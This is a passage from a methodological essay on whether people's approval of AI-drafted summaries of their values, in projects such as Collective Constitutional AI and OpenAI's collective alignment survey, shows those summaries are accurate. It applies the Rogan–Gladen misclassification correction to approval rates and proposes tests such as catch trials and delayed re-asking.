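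Huang and colleagues acknowledge that merging and rewording could make the final principles a less valid record of what the public wanted. They tried to reduce this risk by changing as few words as possible and having three people merge statements independently before settling their disagreements.

The statements that win such votes can also be vague. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that Polis surfaced comments such as "The AI should always do the right thing", and ask whether everyone who voted for such a comment shared the same value. Such a statement is hard to misstate, but a developer learns very little from people's agreement with it.

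OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a newer attempt to use public input, this time on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts and explained their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time.

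Where they disagreed, OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes to the document. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher proposed changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported the intent behind them. Both methods relied on a model's reading of what people had written instead of asking them. OpenAI says that it did not validate the final proposals with participants and that finding the truth would require going back to them.

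The 80% measures how often people and a model ordered responses in the same way. People can agree on an ordering for different reasons, so the figure is not an approval rate for any written principle. OpenAI earlier ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour, which comes closer to a confirmation step. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in collective alignment.

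*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, describes how to produce a small set of statements that together represent the range of opinion in a population, rather than one position that everyone is asked to accept. A person whose view differs from the majority's has a better chance of finding it in such a set than in a single compromise. The researchers required each statement to represent a whole viewpoint, because in their setting a looser definition of representation would have led to vague, inoffensive statements. A follow-up paper by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) introduces a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). Both methods use a language model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement, so a wrong prediction can affect which statements are included.

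The table compares the procedures for which the researchers report a figure that readers might take as a measure of approval.

| Procedure | Who writes the final text | What participants can do about an error in it | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph elicitation | GPT-4, from an interview with the participant or with someone judged to share the value | Ask for changes to the card | 89.1% felt well represented |
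| Habermas Machine | A language model, from the group's opinions and criticisms | Criticise the initial statement, then rank the revised ones | 56% preference over human-written statements |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers, from statements participants wrote and voted on | Nothing once the vote is over | Statements needed a score of at least 0.723 |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Researchers or a reasoning model, from rankings and explanations | Nothing | About 80% agreement with a model's rankings |

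### How closely these procedures resemble the experiments

These procedures are meant to represent people accurately, whereas the choice blindness experiments were designed to deceive them, so the procedures' drafts should contain fewer and smaller errors. A language model is unlikely to tell a woman who opposes abortion that she supports it. It is more likely to drop a condition or replace a firm judgment with something that sounds more tolerant, as the "Religious Adherence" card did.

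The moral survey used complete reversals, so it is a poor guide to how often people would miss such errors. The experiments with American voters are a better guide, especially the online version, in which participants left most of the changes uncorrected even though the instructions invited them to review their answers.

People confirming a values card or a group statement also have advantages over the participants in those experiments. They know that software wrote the text. They do not see a false answer beside their own handwriting, and nobody asks them to defend the text before they have judged it.

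But the text may be harder to judge than a survey answer. Klingefjord and colleagues say people are not used to describing their values as lists of things to pay attention to. The woman in the published interview knew what she thought about abortion and other religions, but she had probably never considered whether she valued "feelings of loyalty and blessing", one of the items on her card. If she had no view on it, she could easily have accepted that line without noticing that it came from the chatbot.

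Klingefjord, Tessler, Huang and their colleagues do not describe testing whether participants would reject a deliberately false statement of their views, and neither does OpenAI. The Habermas Machine experiment that withheld people's criticisms from the system comes closest, but participants ranked the resulting statements against others, and nobody told them that any of the statements represented their own view.

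The direct evidence on accuracy from these projects is also limited, mainly to one published interview, outside raters' judgments of the group statements, and software measurements of which way a statement leans. None of this gives the share of drafts that misstate someone's view. A developer would need that figure, and how often people reject a wrong draft, to estimate how many errors reach the training material.

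## What an approval rate shows and how to test it

An approval rate includes both people who approve a statement that represents their views and people who approve one that does not. A developer who knows how often people approve each kind of statement can use the approval rate to calculate the share of statements that represent people's views.

### Working backwards from approvals

Let *f* be the rate at which people approve a faithful statement and *a* the rate at which they approve a false one. Let *q* be the share of statements that are faithful and *P* the approval rate that the developer observes. Approvals come from both kinds of statement, so

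*P* = *fq* + *a*(1 − *q*).

Solving this for *q* gives

*q* = (*P* − *a*) / (*f* − *a*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on diagnostic testing. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here *f* corresponds to the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, and 1 − *a* to its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Because about 3% of people without HIV also test positive, the corrected estimate is 2.4%.

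Suppose that 500 people each read a statement of their views and 92% approve it. In an online experiment in Argentina by Rieznik and colleagues, participants let stand about 93% of their true answers and 55% of the altered ones. If those rates apply here (*f* = 93% and *a* = 55%), the share of accurate statements, *q*, is (0.92 − 0.55) / (0.93 − 0.55), or about 97%. About 13 of the 500 statements would then be wrong, and people would have approved about seven of them.

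The result is very different if *a* is 91%, the share of swaps that annotators let pass in the experiment by Wu. Then *q* is 0.01 / 0.02, or 50%. Half of the statements, 250, would be wrong, and people would have approved about 228 of them. The developer would see 460 approvals in both cases.

The estimate for the second case is also extremely imprecise. If *f* and *a* are known exactly, the standard error of *q* is

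√(*P*(1 − *P*) / *n*) / (*f* − *a*),

where *n* is the number of respondents. With 500 respondents, the standard error on the approval rate itself is 1.2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.38 turns this into about 3 points, but dividing by 0.02 turns it into 61 points. Since *q* can only lie between 0% and 100%, the approval rate then says almost nothing. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 73,600 respondents.

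The table shows how the estimate changes with *a* when *P* is 92%, *f* is 93% and *n* is 500.

| False statements approved (*a*) | Statements that are faithful (*q*) | Standard error of *q* | Approved statements that are faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 97% | 3 points | 98% |
| 80% | 92% | 9 points | 93% |
| 88% | 80% | 24 points | 81% |
| 91% | 50% | 61 points | 51% |

The last column, *fq* / *P*, is never much higher than *q*, so learning that a particular person said yes adds little to what the developer already believed about the drafts. A no is more informative. If *a* is 55%, people reject a false statement more than six times as often as a faithful one (45% against 7%), so developers should read the rejections closely, even when there are few of them.

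The formula does not require *f* to be larger than *a*, and Edwards and colleagues note that it still works for tests that do worse than chance. If people approved 85% of accurate drafts but 95% of drafts that made them sound wiser than they are, an approval rate of 92% would mean that only 30% of the drafts were accurate, and a rise in approval would mean that this share was falling. Nobody has shown that this happens, but people may well prefer a draft that flatters them, so a developer should not assume that the most popular drafting method is the most accurate.

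### What the calculation takes for granted

One value of *a* comes from political answers and the other from AI responses that the annotators had no personal stake in, so neither comes from a summary of someone's moral views. Errors in a draft written in good faith are probably subtler than a reversal, and people probably miss them more often. The value of *a* for a reconciled position may therefore be higher than 55%, but nobody seems to have measured it.

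Using error rates from another setting is a general weakness of the method. Edwards and colleagues say that valid results require rates that carry over to the main study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its calibration set (the sample used to measure the error rates) contained no pairs of human reviews, so applying the rates to such pairs relies on an assumption that the paper calls plausible but untested. Applying Argentine voters' error rates to a volunteer's views on lying requires a much stronger assumption.

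A developer needs to know *a* more precisely when it is high. If *a* is between 45% and 65%, *q* is between 98% and 96%, so the uncertainty hardly matters. Wu's 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from 86.2% to 94.2%. At the low end, the estimated share of faithful statements is 85%, and it falls to zero when *a* is 92%. At 93% the formula divides by zero, and at 94.2% it gives a share above 100%. An impossible result like this means that the assumed rates cannot all be right, which is useful to know when a developer has taken them from elsewhere.

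The estimate of *q* also depends on *f*. If people approve 98% of faithful statements rather than 93%, *q* falls from 97% to 86%, with *a* still at 55%. Developers can measure *f* without deceiving anyone by showing people their own answers, word for word, and counting how many they approve. Estimating a rate near 93% to within two points takes about 625 independent responses. These answers are also simpler than reconciled positions, which people may reject because they are badly written.

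A small calibration set can make the estimate very imprecise. The HIV estimate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the test's specificity was measured on only 32 people. Researchers who use language models as judges face the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects judges' scores with the same estimator and proposes a way to divide the calibration set that shortens the confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the equivalent of *f* − *a* is small.

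The difficulty grows when a developer compares two drafting methods, because each may have its own error rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two versions of an AI evaluation separately, and the difference between them shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2. With only 48 calibration items for each version, the interval around the corrected difference included zero. If one model's drafts received 92% approval and another's 88%, the corrected difference could easily be indistinguishable from zero too.

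The usual interval around *q* can also mislead. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen suggested performs poorly because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. For example, an estimate of 97% with a standard error of 3 points gives an interval that extends past 100%. A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamplings of the data, is safer if it also resamples the calibration data.

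Finally, the formula treats every statement as either faithful or false. A reconciled position departs from something the person said, so comparing it with her earlier answers cannot settle whether it is faithful. A workable standard would be that she still accepts the position after seeing what it changes and what the alternatives are. This is harder to check than whether someone has moved a mark on a scale, and the calculation is meaningless until a developer chooses a standard.

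### Five tests

Some of these tests measure *a*. Others avoid depending on a yes at all.

| Test | What it detects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Catch trial with an altered summary | How often people approve a wrong statement | Deceives people, and covers only the kinds of error the designer plants |
| Picking one's own position out of several | Whether people can tell their position from its rivals | Someone has to write rival drafts of equal quality |
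| Showing the original answers alongside | Errors that people miss because they have forgotten what they said | More to read |
| Asking again after a delay | Views that fade, or that the draft created | A second session, which some people will skip |
| Stating the view before seeing a draft | Drafts that differ from what people would have said unprompted | More effort for participants, and someone has to compare the texts |

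### Planting a wrong summary

A catch trial is an item made wrong on purpose to see how often respondents notice. In a confirmation step, the designer would alter some of the summaries and ask, as usual, whether each one represents the person's view. The share of altered summaries that people approve is *a*.

The planted errors should resemble the drafting model's own errors. If a participant has said that a rule applies "only with fellow Christians", the altered summary can leave out that qualification. The error must also contradict something the participant clearly said. The draft that condemns the nurse would not work as a catch trial for the hospital volunteer, because the volunteer might accept it after thinking about the conflict. The designer could still show one draft to a random half of the people with the same conflict and the other draft to the rest. If both halves approved at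 the same rate, their approval would not depend on how the model had resolved the conflict.

About 96 independent responses are enough to estimate *a* to within 10 points, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 96) is about 0.10. Responses from the same person are not independent, and in Wu's experiment 11 of the 50 participants made all the detections. With that much clustering, four answers from one person give only about as much information as two from different people, so a test with four planted errors per person would need roughly 150 to 220 responses. Planting one error per person avoids the problem and gives people less chance to learn that the summaries are unreliable. As the previous calculation showed, an estimate to within 10 points is good enough if *a* is near a half but nearly useless if *a* is near 90%.

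A processing error in a German panel survey produced something close to a catch trial. The survey reminds households of what they said in the previous interview. In the fourth round, the error led interviewers to tell 393 households that they had been receiving unemployment benefit at the time of the last interview, although they had said then that it had ended. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) linked 354 of these households to official records. The reminder was false for 280 of them, and 64.3% of those went along with it. The other 74 had been receiving the benefit and had misreported it, so the reminder was correct, and 91.9% of them went along with it.

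These figures give *a* = 64.3% and *f* = 91.9% from the same procedure. Of the 354 households, 70.1% accepted the reminder, although it was correct for only 20.9%. Putting the 70.1% into the formula gives about 21%, as it must, because both rates come from these households. But a researcher who had only the 70.1% could have been badly misled.

The comparison with a confirmation step is imperfect. Interviewers asked when the benefit had stopped, not whether the reminder was right, so respondents had to volunteer a correction. The reminder also concerned a fact about income, which people could in principle remember. Memory seems to have mattered a good deal: 80.4% accepted the false reminder if the benefit had ended one to three months before the earlier interview, compared with 48.2% if it had ended 14 months or more before. Measures of motivation, such as whether the interviewer thought the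 respondent was interested, did not predict who would accept it. Paying people more to concentrate may therefore help less than making the original answer easier to recall.

### Picking one's own position out of several

A person who finds it awkward to say no can still choose between drafts. The designer drafts several positions of similar length and polish, including one that resolves the conflict the other way, and asks which is closest to the person's view. If there are *k* drafts and a share *c* of people pick the right one, the share who can tell the drafts apart can be estimated, with a simple correction for guessing, as (*c* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

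Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, ran a version of this with 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for about a month. The participants filled in a standard 57-item values questionnaire, and a language model filled it in for them using only their chats. When participants compared the two resulting charts blind, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. The correction for guessing implies that about half could tell the charts apart, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 78%. The participants were mostly in their early twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks.

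The five who preferred the model's chart may have failed to recognise themselves, or the model may have picked up something that their questionnaire answers missed. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, so people who are impressed by a system may still prefer their own account of their values to the system's.

Written positions are harder to make comparable than charts of scores, because people favour well-written text, as experiments with the Habermas Machine suggest. A clumsy rival draft would therefore make recognition look better than it is. A designer can reduce this risk by having the same model write every draft from the same instructions.

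### Showing the original answers alongside

Most choice blindness experiments hide or alter the participant's original answer, because the trick depends on doing so. Showing people that answer next to the draft should therefore make errors easier to catch. The best evidence for this comes from AI judges, not people. Most of the judges Wu tested corrected a false claim about a choice they could reread.

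A designer could measure the benefit by showing a random half of participants their original answers and comparing how many changes each half asks for. Leaving the answers on the screen may not be enough, so the draft should also mark where it departs from them. The volunteer would then see her rule that lying is always wrong, her judgment that the nurse did nothing wrong, and a note that the draft has changed the rule.

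Showing people their original answer does not help when that answer was itself a slip. They may also stick to it to appear consistent, which would lower *f* for a reconciled position they would otherwise have welcomed.

### Asking again after a delay

Showing people the same draft a week later is a weak test, because accepting a false answer can still affect their views by then. The second interview has to leave the draft out. It could repeat the original questions, or ask about new cases on which the two possible drafts disagree. For example, a nurse might tell a confused patient that her son is coming tomorrow when he is not. Someone who really holds the first draft's view should have no objection, while someone who holds the second's should think the nurse did something wrong.

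If the designer assigned the drafts at random, the later answers also show whether the draft created the view. If the drafts changed nothing, people who read opposite drafts should still give similar answers on average. The test has to allow for ordinary change, since some answers shift within a week even when nobody has altered them. Nobody seems to have run this test on reconciled positions.

### Stating the view before seeing a draft

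A designer can point out the conflict to the person, ask her to resolve it in her own words, and only then show her the draft. People who don't know which raters or which draft is involved can judge whether her answer agrees with the draft.

The best evidence for asking open questions comes from research on testing questionnaires. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) analysed 67 interviews about a draft health survey. The interviewers asked 41 people whether they had understood each question in a particular way that the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely. For example, after a question about people being judged by their own actions, they asked whether the respondent had thought mainly of the judgments of strangers. They asked the other 26 an open question about what they had in mind.

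People confirmed the unlikely reading 45.2% of the time when the interviewer suggested it, and mentioned it 22.8% of the time when the question was open. The gap was wider for people who gave it as their only reading, at 38.6% when it was suggested and 9.6% when the question was open. Part of the difference may be because recognising an interpretation is easier than recalling one, though Conrad and colleagues think that people had too little time to forget. Either way, the interviewer's suggestion led people to agree to a reading they would not have offered themselves.

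People without a bachelor's degree confirmed the suggestion 53% of the time, compared with 31% for those with one. With the open question, the figures were 21% and 26%. If confirmation steps work in the same way, *a* is higher for less educated people, and an equal approval rate in both groups would mean more undetected misstatements among the less educated. Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates for such groups, which requires enough catch trials in each.

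Asking people afterwards whether the draft influenced them is a poor substitute for testing its influence. *First Impressions* (2026) studied readers who saw both AI summaries and user reviews. Summaries that readers had marked as unhelpful often influenced them anyway, and summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as readers ranked them that way.

Stating a view first protects people only if the designer keeps the statement and compares the draft with it. The participants in choice blindness experiments who accepted a different answer had all given their own first. The designer should show any mismatch to the person, who may think that the draft puts her view better than she did.

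### The ethics of planting false summaries

Catch trials are the most direct way to measure *a*, and the only one of the five tests that requires deceiving people. Psychologists generally justify deception on the grounds that the question matters, no honest method would answer it, and participants learn the truth soon afterwards. The choice blindness researchers followed this pattern. An ethics board at Lund University approved the moral survey, and Hall and colleagues asked participants for written consent and explained the trick at the end. Wu gave participants a written explanation and let them withdraw their data, but nobody did.

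Wu writes that the swaps pose "no foreseeable harm", but also argues in the same paper that choice blindness changes preferences. Both claims may be true when people choose between two answers about Venus, because a changed preference there hardly matters. They are harder to reconcile when the choice is about abortion or how to treat a dying parent. Just before a presidential run-off, the Argentine researchers gave people a false verdict on which candidate suited them. This changed few voting intentions, but the researchers could not have known beforehand that the effect would be so small.

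It is also unclear whether debriefing removes a false view. Neither Hall and colleagues nor Wu measured people's views again after telling them the truth, and the lasting shifts in the 2018 political experiments came before any debriefing. The German survey is another reason for care, because among households given a false reminder, 12.0% of those who went along with it then misreported their current benefit status, compared with 1.0% of those who objected. Some of these people were probably careless or confused about dates, and nine of the 22 errors were failures to report a benefit, which believing the reminder would not explain.

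A debriefing for a planted summary should do more than disclose the error. The researcher can show the participant the altered line next to what she originally said, ask for her view again without suggesting an answer, and check that view again a week later. If the researcher first asks whether anything seemed odd and only then explains the trick, as Hall and colleagues did, the debriefing also measures retrospective detection. Some participants will be embarrassed to learn that they approved or defended a moral position they reject, and the researcher should tell them that this is common. If the catch trials run inside a live system, the altered summaries could end up in the training data, and the researcher must prevent this.

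Designers can avoid most of the deception by warning everyone that some summaries contain deliberate errors. The warning makes people more careful, so a value of *a* measured with it applies only if the real confirmation step also includes it. Including it there would suit the developer, who wants people to take more care. The warning may have little effect, however, since eyewitnesses whom researchers warned about possible errors did not detect significantly more of them.

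Another way to estimate *a* is to use the mistakes that drafting models make by accident. A reviewer who compares a sample of drafts with the transcripts will find some. The share of these faulty drafts that people had already approved is an estimate of *a* based on real errors instead of planted ones. This would take a lot of reading if errors are rare, and reviewers may miss the same subtle changes that participants missed.

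### From "did not object" to "reflectively endorses"

A developer can use the tests to match its claims about people to its evidence. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The person did not object to the statement | They saw it and had an easy way to object |
| The person approved the statement | They said yes when asked directly whether it represents their view |
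| Most of the approved statements are faithful | Values of *f* and *a* measured on the same procedure, and an interval around *q* narrow enough to support "most" |
| The person prefers the statement to the alternatives | They picked it from drafts of equal quality, including one that resolves the conflict the other way |
| The person holds the view without the draft's help | They stated it, or judged new cases by it, without the draft in front of them and after a delay, and people shown a different draft did not drift towards that one |
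| The person reflectively endorses the view | They know which of their earlier answers it gives up, have considered the case for the alternatives, and still hold it |

The published approval figures for values cards support the second claim. The third claim is about a collection of statements, so even with a precise estimate that 97% of them are faithful, a developer would not know whether the hospital volunteer's statement is faithful. The claims below it in the table are about individuals and need evidence from each person.

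Someone can meet the last standard without meeting the one before it. If the volunteer had no settled view about lying to confused patients, and the draft made her think about it for the first time, then the draft helped create her view. She can still endorse it reflectively, because that depends on what she does with the view afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether defending a view makes it one's own, but few would say that first meeting a view in someone else's words prevents it from becoming one's own.

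However firmly a person says yes, she has not considered a serious alternative if she has never been shown one, so evidence for the last claim would come from a longer conversation. The researcher would show the volunteer both drafts with the reasons for each, without saying which one the model preferred, and ask which of her earlier answers she is willing to give up. The drafts should not carry her name, since people judge an argument more critically when they think it is someone else's. Afterwards the researcher would tell her how the model chose between them, and she could change her mind. This might take an hour per person, so a developer could do it with a random sample and make only the weaker claims about everyone else.
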